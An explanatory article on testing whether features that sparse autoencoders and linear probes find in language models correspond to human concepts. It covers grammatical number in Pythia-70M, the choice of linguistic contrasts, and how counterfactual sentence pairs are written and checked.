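# Testing whether learned features in language models match human concepts

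## What it means for a feature to match a concept

A language model turns text into long vectors of numbers and computes the next word from them. Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to work out what those numbers stand for. Researchers find patterns in the numbers and name them after concepts people recognise, such as plural, French or toxic. Each name is a hypothesis, typically based on texts where the pattern had a high value. For example, a researcher may name a pattern "plural" after seeing plural nouns in those texts, but most of those nouns may also refer to people or follow "the". Testing the name means finding out which of these properties the pattern corresponds to, and whether the pattern affects what the model writes.

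A concept is a property of text that people can name and that takes distinct values. Grammatical number is a convenient first example because it has only two values in English, singular and plural, and the verb shows which one applies, as in "the man is" and "the men are". Linguists already had a behavioural test for it, in which they give a model a sentence up to the verb and check whether it assigns a higher probability to the correct form. *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* (2022) applied this task to BERT, an older language model, to study how the model encodes and uses number. Passing the task shows that a model handles agreement, but not where in its computation it represents number.

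### From the text to the feature

Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026), in *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, traced how information about the plural moves through Pythia-70M, a small open model with about 70 million parameters. Given the prompt "The men in the park", the model splits the text into tokens, keeping common words whole and breaking rare ones into fragments. It looks up each token in a table of 50,304 entries and gets a vector of 512 numbers. Six layers then add to these vectors. In each layer, an attention component moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) processes each token's vector separately.

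An activation is the vector a model computes for a token at a given layer. For the model to prefer "are" to "is" after "The dogs in the park", the activation at "park" has to contain some trace of the plural subject, "dogs".

That trace need not be in any one of the 512 numbers. Single entries of an activation often respond to several unrelated things, so researchers look for other units. A feature is a direction, a subspace or a unit that a method extracts from activations and that someone claims stands for something. *Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026), a paper on causality in interpretability research, defines a feature by its geometry alone and treats its meaning as an open empirical question, which is a safer starting point for testing.

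In the plural example, Solinsky and Pakhomov found a candidate feature in the first layer, 0:mlp:134, with high values on plural subject nouns such as "men" and low values on singular ones. (The label gives the layer, the component and a serial number.) Attention carries this information to the last token, where a candidate feature in the final layer, 5:attn:966, raises the probability of plural verbs such as "are".

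### Sparse autoencoders and linear probes

Both of these features came from sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network that learns, without labels, to rebuild activations from a few active units out of many thousands. One of its units is a latent. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, give the standard design. For an activation $x$, the SAE computes

$$h = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_E x + b_E), \qquad \hat{x} = W_D h + b_D$$

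The first equation is the encoder. It multiplies the activation by a matrix, adds a constant vector and sets every negative result to zero. The outcome, $h$, has one entry per latent and is much longer than $x$. The second equation is the decoder, which rebuilds the activation as a weighted sum of the columns of $W_D$. Each latent owns one column, and that column is its direction in activation space. Training minimises

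$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert h \rVert_1$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second sums the values of all the latents, so every active latent adds to the loss, and $\lambda$ scales this penalty. Without this sparsity term, an SAE could copy the 512 numbers into 512 of its latents and leave the rest at zero, and we would learn nothing from them. Some designs get sparsity another way. For example, Solinsky and Pakhomov trained SAEs that keep only the 32 largest entries of $h$.

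The SAE's training loss has no term for plural or any other concept because, as Karvonen and colleagues explain, nobody has a list of the true features inside a language model to train against. Training without such a list also lets an SAE find patterns that nobody had thought to look for, which is the method's attraction. The latents get their names only after training. In the usual automated procedure, a second language model reads texts that activated a latent and writes a description. A judge model then uses the description to predict which new texts will activate the latent, and its accuracy becomes the latent's interpretability score.

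With a linear probe, the researcher starts by choosing a concept, then labels texts with its values and trains a linear classifier to predict the label from the activation $x$. For grammatical number, the probe estimates the probability of "plural" as $\sigma(w \cdot x + b)$, where $\sigma$ maps any real number to a value between 0 and 1 and the learned vector $w$ is the feature. The probe covers only the chosen concept, whereas a researcher using an SAE must search thousands of candidate features.

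A probe trained to detect plurals may pick up length instead if the plural texts in its training set are also longer. Counterfactual pairs address this problem. The two texts in each pair are meant to differ in only one concept, as in "The man that the dog bites" and "The men that the dog bites". In *I Predict Therefore I Am*, Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025) train probes on such pairs for 27 two-valued concepts and compare SAE latents with the probes' outputs. They warn that the pairs are hard to construct, even for human annotators.

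Both methods rely on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that language models represent human concepts linearly in their activations. Liu and colleagues distinguish three forms of it. Concepts may be directions, so that the activation for "men" minus the one for "women" is close to "king" minus "queen". Concepts may be manipulable, so that adding such a difference to an activation changes that concept and no others. Finally, a linear probe may be able to read a concept's value. They argue that all three forms follow from one approximate relation, $f(x) \approx A \log p(c \mid x) + b$, where $f(x)$ is the final activation for text $x$, the vector $\log p(c \mid x)$ holds the log-probability of each combination of concept values given that text, and $A$ and $b$ are fixed. The derivation assumes, among other things, that the model has learned next-token prediction essentially perfectly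 and that texts almost determine their underlying concepts. Real models and texts only partly meet these conditions. Joshi and colleagues add that some concepts may need a subspace of several dimensions, in which case probes trained on different data will find different directions, each partly right.

### Why a low reconstruction error is not enough

An SAE can reconstruct activations almost perfectly without finding the parts that the model is made of. Karvonen and colleagues give the example of an SAE with unlimited latents, only one of which is active at a time. It could devote one latent to every activation it meets and reconstruct them all without error. It would then be a lookup table, with no latent for the concept of plural.

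Real SAEs are less extreme, but sparsity can still make their latents differ from human concepts. Suppose one concept implies another, as "pig" implies "mammal". If each concept had its own latent, both would be active on "pig", which is less sparse than having one active. So training favours a latent for pigs and another for mammals other than pigs. Karvonen and colleagues describe this effect, called feature absorption, with a latent that is active on 95% of the tokens beginning with S and inactive on the rest for no apparent reason. Someone who checks only the texts on which the latent is active will miss these exceptions.

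More generally, many different sets of latents can give the same reconstruction error. Adding an invertible mixing step after the encoder and undoing it before the decoder leaves the rebuilt activation unchanged, but each new latent is now a blend of old ones. The sparsity penalty is meant to rule out such blends, and it rules out many. According to Joshi and colleagues, it does not rule out enough, because several sparse solutions can reach similar values of the loss.

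The missing property is called identifiability. Concepts are identifiable if the data and assumptions determine them uniquely, apart from the order and scale of the latents, which don't matter here. Variation in the data helps. If sentiment and topic always change together in the texts, a method has no basis for separating them. This is a second reason to want counterfactual pairs, besides checking that a probe detects the intended concept.

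Solinsky and Pakhomov trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on Pythia-70M that explained 80–90% of the variance in almost every component of the model. SAEs trained on the same model when its weights were still random explained about the same share. Solinsky and Pakhomov conclude that much of the regularity an SAE captures comes from the distribution of tokens in the text and was there before the model was trained.

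Reconstruction error still has some value. Liu and colleagues compared four kinds of SAE and found that those with better reconstruction generally matched their 27 concepts more closely. But in a larger comparison of more than 200 SAEs, Karvonen and colleagues found that the Matryoshka design, which trains nested sets of latents, did slightly worse on reconstruction at a given sparsity and substantially better at keeping concepts apart. Very poor reconstruction is a reason to distrust an SAE, but good reconstruction is almost no evidence that its latents are named correctly.

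### Three claims of growing strength

"This is the plural feature" can mean at least three things, and much confusion in the literature comes from presenting evidence for one as evidence for another. The weakest claim is readability, that the concept can be read from the feature. Selectivity is the claim that the feature responds to this concept and not to others. The strongest claim is use, that the model relies on the feature when it produces the concept.

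Joshi and colleagues sort evidence using the causal ladder, a scheme from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The lowest rung is association (does A go with B?), the next is intervention (does changing A change B?), and the top is the counterfactual (for this particular input, would changing A have changed B?). Evidence from one rung does not establish a claim on the next rung up.

Readability requires only that a feature's values be associated with the concept. Researchers can test this by labeling some texts, recording the feature's values, and checking that the values predict the labels on texts held back from training. Automated descriptions of latents are also evidence only of association, since they describe when a latent is active and not its effects. Even as evidence of association, they need care. Joshi and colleagues cite work in which such descriptions scored well on random structure.

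To test selectivity, the texts must also vary in other respects. In Pythia-70M, for example, latent we:108, from the SAE for the model's table of token vectors, is high on "men", "children", "workers" and "voters". Solinsky and Pakhomov found that it mainly marks plurals that refer to people, while a different latent, we:1173, covers many inanimate objects such as lamps, trucks and buckets. A test that used only nouns for people would wrongly pass we:108 as a general plural feature. To tell "plural" from "plural and human", a test needs "lamp" and "lamps" as well as "man" and "men". No finite set of texts can rule out every rival concept, so a claim of selectivity always holds relative to the concepts the test varied.

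A counterfactual pair involves an intervention on the text, so it can show that changing the number of a noun changes the feature, but not that the feature then changes the verb.

Testing whether a model uses a feature requires intervening on the feature itself. The usual method is the interchange intervention, which gives the feature the value it takes on another input. When Solinsky and Pakhomov gave feature 0:mlp:134 in plural sentences the value it takes in singular ones, the later feature 5:attn:966 moved on average about three quarters of the way to its own value for singular sentences, and the model's preference shifted towards singular verbs. The reverse swap worked less well. Nearly all the number features they found on nouns mark the plural, and they suggest that the model treats singular as the default. Someone who searched for a singular feature, or who tested only the swap from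 singular to plural, could have drawn the wrong conclusion about how the model handles number.

Even when a probe is accurate, we can only guess whether the model uses the information the probe detects unless we intervene on that information. Joshi and colleagues give the example of BERT, where a linear probe can identify parts of speech with over 97% accuracy. When other researchers removed the information that such probes rely on, BERT's language modelling barely got worse.

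A successful intervention is not enough to show that a feature matches a concept either. Another latent in Pythia-70M, 4:mlp:961, strongly and consistently promoted plural verbs when Solinsky and Pakhomov set its value at the end of prompts like "The man that the dog sees". But in undisturbed runs, its value depended on whether "dog", the noun inside the clause, was singular or plural, although the coming verb has to agree with "man". The model was therefore not using the latent for this kind of agreement. Solinsky and Pakhomov concluded that a candidate feature must also take clearly different values in ordinary runs, depending on whether the context calls for it. This check is easy to run and would catch many overstatements about steering, the practice of changing activations during generation to change the output.

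A feature that passes both checks may not be the only one the model uses for the concept. Pythia-70M, for example, has another plural latent, 0:mlp:829, whose effects on later features are almost the same as those of 0:mlp:134. The claim that the model could not have produced the plural without one particular feature is a claim of necessity, which Joshi and colleagues place on the counterfactual rung. Such a claim needs further assumptions about what stays fixed when the feature changes.

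In a pilot study, Joshi and colleagues compared the wording of 186 claims from 50 papers with the methods used to support them, and judged that roughly half could be read as stronger than the evidence allowed. The figure depends on how one interprets verbs such as "encodes", which they count as a counterfactual claim but many researchers use to mean only that a probe worked. Readers cannot tell which meaning is intended unless researchers state which kind of claim they are making.

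A test that can bear on all three claims goes in this order:

1. Choose the concept, its values and the other concepts from which it must be told apart.
2. Write counterfactual pairs and check that each differs only where it should.
3. Record the feature's values on the pairs and score the match on texts not used to find the feature.
4. Vary the other concepts, especially those that usually occur together with the target.
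5. Intervene on the feature in both directions, and check that the target concept changes in the output while the others stay put.
6. Compare every score with controls such as random directions and an untrained model.

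## Choosing the concepts to test

A linguistic axis is a contrast between two values of one linguistic property, such as singular and plural. A typical test averages results over many axes, so the choice of axes determines what the average describes. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) uses 27 axes, and the set is worth studying in detail because the paper gives an example and a pair count for each one.

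### The 27 contrasts

Park and colleagues asked whether each concept has its own direction in the vectors of LLaMA-2, an open model with seven billion parameters. The model stores an output vector of 4,096 numbers for each of its 32,000 tokens, and it scores a candidate next token by multiplying that token's vector by the final activation. For a contrast such as male and female, they took word pairs like "king" and "queen", subtracted one word's output vector from the other's, and averaged the differences. They then checked whether each pair's difference pointed in roughly the same direction as the average of the others. It did for every contrast except the one between things and their parts.

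| Family | Contrasts, each with an example and its number of pairs | Total pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Verb inflection (6) | accept → accepts (32); add → adding (31); accept → accepted (47); adding → adds (27); adding → added (34); adds → added (29) | 200 |
| Verb derivation (4) | accept → acceptable (6); begin → beginner (14); compile → compilation (8); agree → agreement (11) | 39 |
| Adjective forms (4) | able → unable (5); according → accordingly (18); bad → worse (19); bad → worst (9) | 51 |
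| Noun and pronoun attributes (6) | album → albums (63); actor → actress (11); he → his (4); Austria → Vienna (15); ant → black (21); bus → seats (13) | 127 |
| Word choice and capitals (3) | brief → long (20); bad → terrible (32); always → Always (34) | 86 |
| Translation (4) | April → avril (46); ami → Freund (35); année → año (35); Arbeit → trabajo (22) | 138 |

Most of the list comes from the Bigger Analogy Test Set (BATS). *Analogy-based Detection of Morphological and Semantic Relations With Word Embeddings* (Gladkova, Drozd and Matsuoka, 2016) introduced BATS for word embeddings, an older technique that gives each word one fixed vector. BATS has 40 relations with 50 word pairs each. Ten relations are inflectional, ten are derivational, and twenty concern meaning or facts about the world.

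It is not entirely clear how many of these relations Park and colleagues used. Their main text says that 22 contrasts came from BATS, but their appendix says 18, with eight more from ChatGPT-4 and one from a file of capital cities. Going by the appendix, they used nearly all, and probably all, of the ten inflectional relations. Their 63 plural pairs are more than either of the two BATS lists of plurals holds, so they presumably merged the lists. They also used six of the ten derivational relations, but only three of the other twenty.

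The method needs one vector per word, so Park and colleagues kept only words that LLaMA-2 stores as a single token. They excluded "princess", for example, because the model splits it into "prin" and "cess". This filter removes derived words most often because they tend to be long. It leaves 47 pairs for accept → accepted, but only six for accept → acceptable and five for able → unable. A direction averaged over five pairs is a rough estimate. Some of the remaining tokens are also ambiguous. The French word "est" is also a fragment of the English "estuary", so the same vector represents both.

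### Causal separability

Park and colleagues define a concept as any factor of variation that can change in isolation. Two concepts $W$ and $Z$ are causally separable if the output $Y(W=w, Z=z)$ is well defined for every combination of values $w$ and $z$. Gender and the choice between English and French are causally separable, because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" fill all four combinations. English-or-French and English-or-Russian are not, because setting the first to French and the second to Russian would require a word that is both French and Russian.

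Researchers don't need a model to check whether two concepts are separable. They can try to write an example of each of the four combinations. The result determines what they can fairly expect of a feature. Gender and language are separable, so a gender feature is flawed if intervening on it also changes the language. But no feature could turn English into French without also affecting the contrast between English and Russian. The four combinations don't have to be equally common, so gender and language would still be separable even if most French text were about men.

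Park and colleagues expected separable concepts to have perpendicular directions. Ordinary angles cannot test this, because training does not fix them. If someone multiplies every output vector by an invertible matrix $A$ and every final activation by $A^{-\top}$, all the next-token probabilities stay the same while the angles change. They therefore used another inner product,

$$\langle u, v \rangle_C = u^\top \, \mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1} \, v,$$

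where $\gamma$ is the output vector of a token drawn at random from the vocabulary. The choice rests on the assumption that knowing whether a random word is French, say, tells us little about whether it is male or female.

By this measure, most of the 27 directions were nearly perpendicular, with clusters among the verbs and among the languages. Capitalisation overlapped with three of the four language pairs, which makes some sense because German capitalises all its nouns. But *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a critique on LessWrong, argues that this orthogonality occurs practically everywhere, even where it should not. Two random directions in a 4,096-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular anyway, so a small inner product is weak evidence that two concepts are separable, much weaker than finding the four words.

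### What else an axis needs

Besides being separable, a usable axis needs discrete values that a small edit can switch. Readers also need to agree on the value, and the model needs to handle the contrast. Several of the 27 axes don't meet all of these requirements.

Ant → black and Austria → Vienna are relations between two things. "Ant" and "black" are not two values of one property, and they differ in part of speech and topic as well as in whatever the contrast is meant to isolate. Many ordinary concepts are also hard to test with contrasting pairs, because they have a name but no opposite. One example, from Park, Choe and colleagues (2025), is whether a text is about an animal. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* extends their earlier method to give such concepts a vector without a contrast, and estimates vectors for more than 900 concepts from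 WordNet, a database that sorts English words by meaning. Testing "animal" with pairs requires picking an alternative, such as plants or machines, and the result will probably depend on that choice.

The size of the edit matters because each extra word changed is another possible explanation for a change in the feature. Adding an "s" to "album" introduces few other explanations, but making an angry paragraph calm usually means rewriting most of it.

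An axis on which independent readers often disagree is better left out, or at least scored separately. Park and colleagues use the pair bad → terrible for frequent and infrequent words, but many readers would say that the two words differ in intensity, and BATS itself has a separate relation for near-synonyms of different strength, such as "cry" and "scream". Liu and colleagues point out that a speaker's intent, tone or implied meaning can shape a sentence without being visible in it. Two careful readers may then assign different values, even with more detailed labelling instructions.

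Finally, if the model cannot handle the contrast, the absence of a feature is evidence about the model, not about the method for finding features. For one of their interventions, Park and colleagues had ChatGPT-4 write sentence openings whose next word should be "king", such as "Long live the", and discarded any for which LLaMA-2 did not rank that word first. The filter is sensible, but it limits the conclusion to texts the model already gets right, so the share of discarded texts belongs in the results.

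### Counting the independent contrasts

The six verb contrasts use only four verb forms. Let $b$, $s$, $g$ and $d$ be the output vectors for "add", "adds", "adding" and "added". Three contrasts start from the base form and give $s-b$, $g-b$ and $d-b$. The others follow by subtraction:

$$s-g = (s-b)-(g-b)$$
$$d-g = (d-b)-(g-b)$$
$$d-s = (d-b)-(s-b)$$

The published list contains exactly these six pairs, which are all the ways to pair four forms. They span at most three independent directions, so a linear method that gets the first three right will get the rest right almost automatically. The match is not exact in practice because the six averages use slightly different sets of verbs, with counts ranging from 27 to 47.

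The language pairs have the same problem. French to German plus German to Spanish equals French to Spanish, so the four translation contrasts also span at most three directions. One can find such cases in any list by drawing a dot for each value and a line for each contrast. A connected group of $n$ dots can supply at most $n-1$ independent directions, however many lines it has. By this count, the 27 contrasts span at most 23 directions.

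Even 23 overstates the number of independent tests, because many of the contrasts share a word. Suppose the vectors for "add" ($b$), "adds" ($s$) and "adding" ($g$) were orthogonal and equal in length. The differences $s-b$ and $g-b$ would still have a cosine of ½, because both subtract $b$. The verb contrasts would therefore cluster somewhat even in a model that had learned nothing about verbs. Park and colleagues attribute the clusters to similarity of meaning, which may well be part of the explanation. But shared words would also produce the pattern they report, in which English to French overlaps strongly with the two other contrasts that involve French and hardly at all with German to Spanish.

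The remedy is to drop the redundant contrasts, or to average within each connected group first and count the group once.

### Starting from a linguist's taxonomy

*LinguaLens* (Jing, Yao and colleagues, 2025) uses 145 phenomena from linguistics textbooks as its concepts, 99 in English and 46 in Chinese. They come from morphology (the forms of words), syntax (their arrangement), semantics (meaning) and pragmatics (use in context). The English ones include the past tense, noun plurals, relative clauses, metaphor and politeness. Each phenomenon has 50 sentence pairs, in which only one sentence contains the phenomenon. The researchers wrote five pairs by hand, had a language model expand them to 50, edited the results and had volunteers cross-check them.

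Pairs of whole sentences can test concepts that single words cannot express, such as the passive voice, but they are less tightly controlled. One published pair changes "stabilize" to "stable", producing the ungrammatical sentence "He was able to stable the situation". A latent that separates such pairs may be detecting errors. A taxonomy can also be redundant. The list of 145 phenomena has separate entries for the past tense, the irregular past tense, the past progressive and the past perfect, so it provides fewer than 145 independent tests.

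Jing and colleagues searched the latents of sparse autoencoders for all 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B. They count a latent as "on" for a sentence if its activation reaches the latent's median over the corpus. Their first score, feature representation confidence (FRC), combines two probabilities:

$$\mathrm{PS} = P(\text{on with the phenomenon} \mid \text{off without it})$$
$$\mathrm{PN} = P(\text{off without the phenomenon} \mid \text{on with it})$$
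$$\mathrm{FRC} = \frac{2 \cdot \mathrm{PS} \cdot \mathrm{PN}}{\mathrm{PS} + \mathrm{PN}}$$

A latent might be on only for the sentence with the phenomenon in 40 of the 50 pairs, on for both sentences in five, off for both in two, and on only for the sentence without the phenomenon in three. PS is then 40/42, PN is 40/45, and the FRC is 0.92. Neither fraction counts the three reversed pairs. A latent with 20 correct pairs and 30 reversed ones would therefore get a perfect FRC, so anyone who uses this score should also report the number of reversed pairs.

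For the latents they selected, the average FRC in English was 0.75 for morphology, 0.82 for syntax, 0.78 for semantics and 0.79 for pragmatics. In Chinese, the averages were 0.64, 0.86, 0.74 and 0.70, in the same order. These numbers are probably somewhat too high, because they used the same 50 pairs to pick the best latents from a very large pool and to score them. In a separate, more reassuring check, the latent for the past tense was on in all 80 past-tense sentences and in none of the sentences with the suffixes -er, -ing, -less or -ness. Participles such as "broken" would have been a harder control.

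The second score, feature intervention confidence (FIC), measures whether a latent affects the output. Jing and colleagues set the latent to 10 to enhance the phenomenon and to 0 to suppress it, and GPT-4o, a model from OpenAI, judged whether the phenomenon had become more or less prominent. Random latents from the same layer served as a baseline. If $p$ is the success rate for the chosen latent and $q$ the rate for random ones, the two effects are

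$$E_{\text{enhance}} = \frac{p-q}{1-q}, \qquad E_{\text{suppress}} = \frac{p-q}{p},$$

and the FIC is their harmonic mean, reported as a percentage. For politeness, enhancement worked in 60% of trials against 32% for random latents, and suppression in 44% against 20%, which gives an FIC of 46.9. For the past tense, the rates were 12% against 4% and 48% against 44%, for an FIC of 8.3. With about 50 trials per latent, a gap of four percentage points could easily be chance.

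When an effect is in the wrong direction, the formula replaces it with half its absolute size, so a larger wrong effect raises the score. Similes got an FIC of 6.9 even though setting the simile latents to 0 suppressed similes less often than setting random latents to 0. The four success rates are safer to read than the combined score.

Politeness appeared easier to control than tense, but the difference may reflect the layer as much as the concept, because the politeness latent came from layer 31, the last one, and the past-tense latent came from layer 8.

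To see where the different phenomena appear, Jing and colleagues ran 50 English sentences through the model and noted which of the latents they had identified were most active at each layer. They describe four stages:

- Layers 0–2: word forms and basic syntax
- Layers 3–8: complex syntax, such as relative clauses and cleft sentences
- Layers 9–16: discourse and pragmatics, such as tag questions and politeness
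- Layers 17–31: deeper meaning and rhetoric, such as personification

The boundaries are soft, since metaphor is among the top ten phenomena for layers 3–8 and again for layers 17–31, and politeness is on both of the last two lists. Still, if the general order is right, a test at a single layer favours some concepts over others. Park and colleagues worked only with the final activation and the output vectors, so their 27 results do not show at which layer a contrast first becomes readable.

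### Checking that an axis is more than English spelling

Most English plurals end in "s", so a feature that only detects a final "s" would do well on a test for plurals that uses pairs like "album" and "albums". Examples from other languages can separate spelling from grammar. In German, "der Schauspieler ist" means "the actor is" and "die Schauspieler sind" means "the actors are". The noun is spelled the same in both, so only the article and the verb show the number.

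In *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts* (2025), Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues made this comparison for 23 languages, including Arabic, Hindi, Korean and Russian, which use different scripts. They used Llama-3-8B, which learned mostly from English text, and Aya-23-8B, a model designed for these 23 languages. They took their labels from Universal Dependencies, a collection of sentences with grammatical annotations, and kept only concepts labeled in at least six languages.

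Brinkmann and colleagues trained a linear probe on activations from layer 16 for each concept and language, and estimated which sparse autoencoder latents most influenced the probe's output. They then compared the top 32 latents across languages. For a given concept, up to half were the same, and one latent was among the most influential for grammatical gender in all 15 languages that mark it. Removing the latents that at least two languages shared lowered the probes' performance on Llama-3-8B to an average of 61%, close to chance. Removing only the most widely shared quarter of these latents lowered it to 64%, so a fairly small group accounts for most of what the probes detect.

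In *LinguaLens*, however, Jing and colleagues found that English and Chinese shared fewer latents for morphology and syntax than for semantics and pragmatics. But they compared only two morphological phenomena, and Chinese has little inflection to compare. Brinkmann and colleagues had excluded concepts that few languages mark, and they found more overlap for widespread ones such as number. Both results are compatible with models sharing grammar across languages to the extent that the languages do.

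In the same data, separable concepts can share latents. Two different grammatical values shared 13.9% of their multilingual latents on average, but singular and masculine shared 40.6%. Number and gender can vary independently, as in French "il", "elle", "ils" and "elles", but many languages mark both in a single word or ending. An axis for number in such a language should therefore use masculine and feminine words equally.

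Brinkmann and colleagues also intervened on single latents while the model translated between English, French, German and Turkish. Changing the latent for tense, number or gender often changed that property in the translation and rarely changed the others. For some concepts, one latent was not enough. The researchers also had to push activations far beyond their normal range and tune them for each concept and language, and the model sometimes produced nonsense. They judged the translations using the same probes that had helped them select the latents, which is a weaker test than having human readers check the translations.

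### How easy pairs shape the average

Inflection and translation contrasts are the easiest to build, because a grammar table or a bilingual dictionary supplies the word pairs. In the set of 27 contrasts, nine are inflectional and four are translations. Together they make up just under half of the contrasts but 67% of the word pairs (429 of 641). No contrast concerns sentence structure, tone or politeness. A high average over the set is therefore mainly evidence about inflection and translation, especially if every pair counts equally.

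Research on word embeddings shows how much the mix of concepts can affect a test's score. Gladkova and colleagues tested GloVe, a standard embedding method, on analogies such as "man is to king as woman is to what?". It scored 80.4% on the popular Google analogy test and 28.5% on BATS. In the Google test, two versions of the relation between capitals and countries made up 57% of the questions about meaning. In BATS, inflection was the easiest of the four types, and only three of the ten derivational relations reached 20%. We can't infer much about current language models from these scores, but an average over an unbalanced list can mislead in the same way for any model.

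The missing concepts would not necessarily score lower. In *LinguaLens*, morphology had the lowest average FRC of the four branches in both languages. Neither a good nor a bad result for inflection carries over to other kinds of concept. Researchers should therefore report a score for each family of axes before any overall average. They should also report the number of independent directions in each family and list the axes they dropped, with reasons. Without that list, readers cannot tell whether a concept such as sarcasm is missing because the method failed on it or because nobody managed to write the pairs.

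## Writing and checking counterfactual pairs

Liu and colleagues explain that counterfactual pairs are hard to write because meaning is complex and the context needs precise control. In their main experiments, they avoided the problem by reusing the 27 word-pair contrasts of Park and colleagues. Anyone testing a concept outside that list has to write and check new pairs.

### Four sources of pairs

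| Source | What it controls | What it costs | What tends to leak in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word lists | Everything around the word, because there is no other text | Almost nothing | Word frequency, number of tokens, spelling, second meanings |
| Templates | The surrounding words, their order and most of the topic | Some writing and a grammar check | Forced changes such as "is" to "are", quirks of a few sentence frames |
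| Human edits | Topic and wording, as far as the editor is careful | Wages for edits and labels | Length, sentiment, typing errors, habits of individual editors |
| Rewrites by a language model | What the prompt lists, though not reliably | Little money, a lot of checking | Length, tone, added details, reordered content |

Word lists are the natural choice for inflection and translation, but the single-token filter greatly shortens them. Liu and colleagues list 158 country–capital pairs and 228 German–Spanish pairs, presumably counted before filtering, whereas Park and colleagues kept 15 and 22. The filter equalises the number of tokens but not word frequency. Most English plurals are rarer than their singulars, so a feature that responds to rare words could do fairly well on a test for plurals.

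A template is a sentence with a slot, such as "The ___ near the door". Templates test a word in context and produce many pairs with little work. Twenty nouns in ten templates make 200 pairs, but the set still covers only twenty nouns, and the results may not hold in other templates. Grammar can also force additional changes. Making "dog" plural in "this dog is" gives "these dogs are", which changes all three words.

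Having people edit ordinary text is the obvious way to get counterfactual pairs for concepts that no single word expresses. A language model can edit faster, but it often also polishes or lengthens the text. Either method requires a decision about how much else should change along with the concept, and the two datasets below differ on this.

### Edits by people

*CEBaB* (Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues, 2022) introduced an early large collection of human edits. The researchers paid crowdworkers to rewrite each of 2,299 OpenTable restaurant reviews as if a single aspect of the visit had been different. The aspects were food, service, ambiance and noise, and each could be positive, negative or unknown. In a simplified example, a review praises the lobster and the decor but complains about a rude waiter. To change the food label to negative, the editor writes "terrible lobster" and leaves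 the rest unchanged.

The result was 15,089 texts, including the originals. Five workers labelled each edit, and in 99% of cases the majority agreed that the aspect now had the intended value. Workers earned $0.25 per edit and $0.35 for every ten texts they labelled. At these rates, 100 edits, each labelled by five workers, would cost at least $42.50, so money is probably not the main obstacle to collecting such pairs.

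The edits were often large. Abraham and colleagues counted the character changes in each edit and divided by the length of the longer text. The distances cluster around 0.28 and 0.77, so many pairs differ in most of their text. Some edits also made smaller unintended changes. One meant to vary the service also changed "quiet" to "quite". Another, meant to add noise, replaced "a HOTEL restaurant" with "an extremely loud restaurant", which also removed the hotel.

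A more serious failure passed the label check. One edit reads "We hated our afternoon at Shorebreak!" and another reads "We loved our afternoon at Shorebreak!" The ambiance label changes from negative to unknown, and a majority of the labellers agreed with both values, but the overall rating also changes from one star to five. A feature that distinguishes these two texts is probably tracking general approval, which was not on the list of aspects.

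Abraham and colleagues also compared 176 cases in which two edits of the same review had the same goal. The final ratings usually differed by one star at most. This is reassuring for a study of star ratings but less so for a test of internal features, because a feature can respond to a single word that has no effect on the rating.

CEBaB was built to test methods for explaining a model's output. Several of these methods are meant to estimate how much a concept, such as good food, affects a classifier's predicted rating. Researchers can check an estimate by running the classifier on both texts in an edited pair and comparing the actual change in rating with the estimated one. Most methods did no better than a simple baseline that substituted a different review with the same predicted aspect values. The models tested were BERT, GPT-2 and others of that generation, so the scores are mainly of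 historical interest, but the way the edits were collected and labelled is still a useful example to follow.

### Text generated from a causal model

An edited review contains what a crowdworker thinks the diner would have written, and nobody can check whether the crowdworker is right. *LIBERTy* (Toker, Calderon and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by generating both texts from a structural causal model (SCM). An SCM is a set of equations that compute each variable from its causes and a random noise term. Because the researchers wrote the equations and recorded the noise, they can calculate what would have happened if one variable had been different.

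One of their datasets consists of interviews between a nurse and a human resources officer. Its SCM includes gender $G$ (0 for female, 1 for male), race $R$ (numbered 0 to 3) and hospital department $D$ (0 for family practice, 1 for intensive care, 2 for psychiatry, 3 for emergency). The equation for the department is

$$D = \min(3, \max(0, \mathrm{round}(0.5\,G + 0.4\,R + 0.4 + \varepsilon_D))),$$

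where $\varepsilon_D$ is the noise. After computing all the concepts, Toker and colleagues give their values to GPT-4o, along with a template for the interview and a short persona with personal details. GPT-4o then writes the text. It runs at temperature zero, which means that it always picks the most probable next token. Otherwise, random choices during writing could produce an entirely different story for the second text.

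A counterfactual takes three steps, which again come from Judea Pearl:

1. Keep the noise, the template and the persona of the original text.
2. Set the target concept to its new value.
3. Recompute every concept that depends on it and have GPT-4o write the text again.

In a published example, James is an African American nurse ($R=0$) in psychiatry. If his noise term was 0.8, his department value is 0.5 + 0 + 0.4 + 0.8 = 1.7, which rounds to 2 (psychiatry). Changing the gender to female removes the 0.5, leaving 1.2, which rounds to 1 (intensive care). The second interview is therefore with a woman in intensive care, as in the published pair.

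The true counterfactual is known only in that it follows from the equations and GPT-4o's behaviour. Toker and colleagues call these reference counterfactuals "silver" rather than gold because the process and the texts are synthetic. They don't claim that gender affects nurses' careers in this way. They want to measure how a model responds to the texts, and the equations don't have to describe the real world for that.

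They define two effects on the output $f$ of a model, which here is a vector with one probability per class. For a change in concept $C$ from $c$ to $c'$, the causal concept effect (CaCE) is the average effect over all texts:

$$\mathrm{CaCE}_f(c \to c') = \mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid do(C=c')] - \mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid do(C=c)]$$

The individual causal concept effect (ICaCE) is the effect for one text $x_\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ stands for everything that stays fixed, including the persona and the template:

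$$\mathrm{ICaCE}_f(x_\varepsilon, c \to c') = \mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid do(C=c', \mathcal{E}=\varepsilon)] - f(x_\varepsilon)$$

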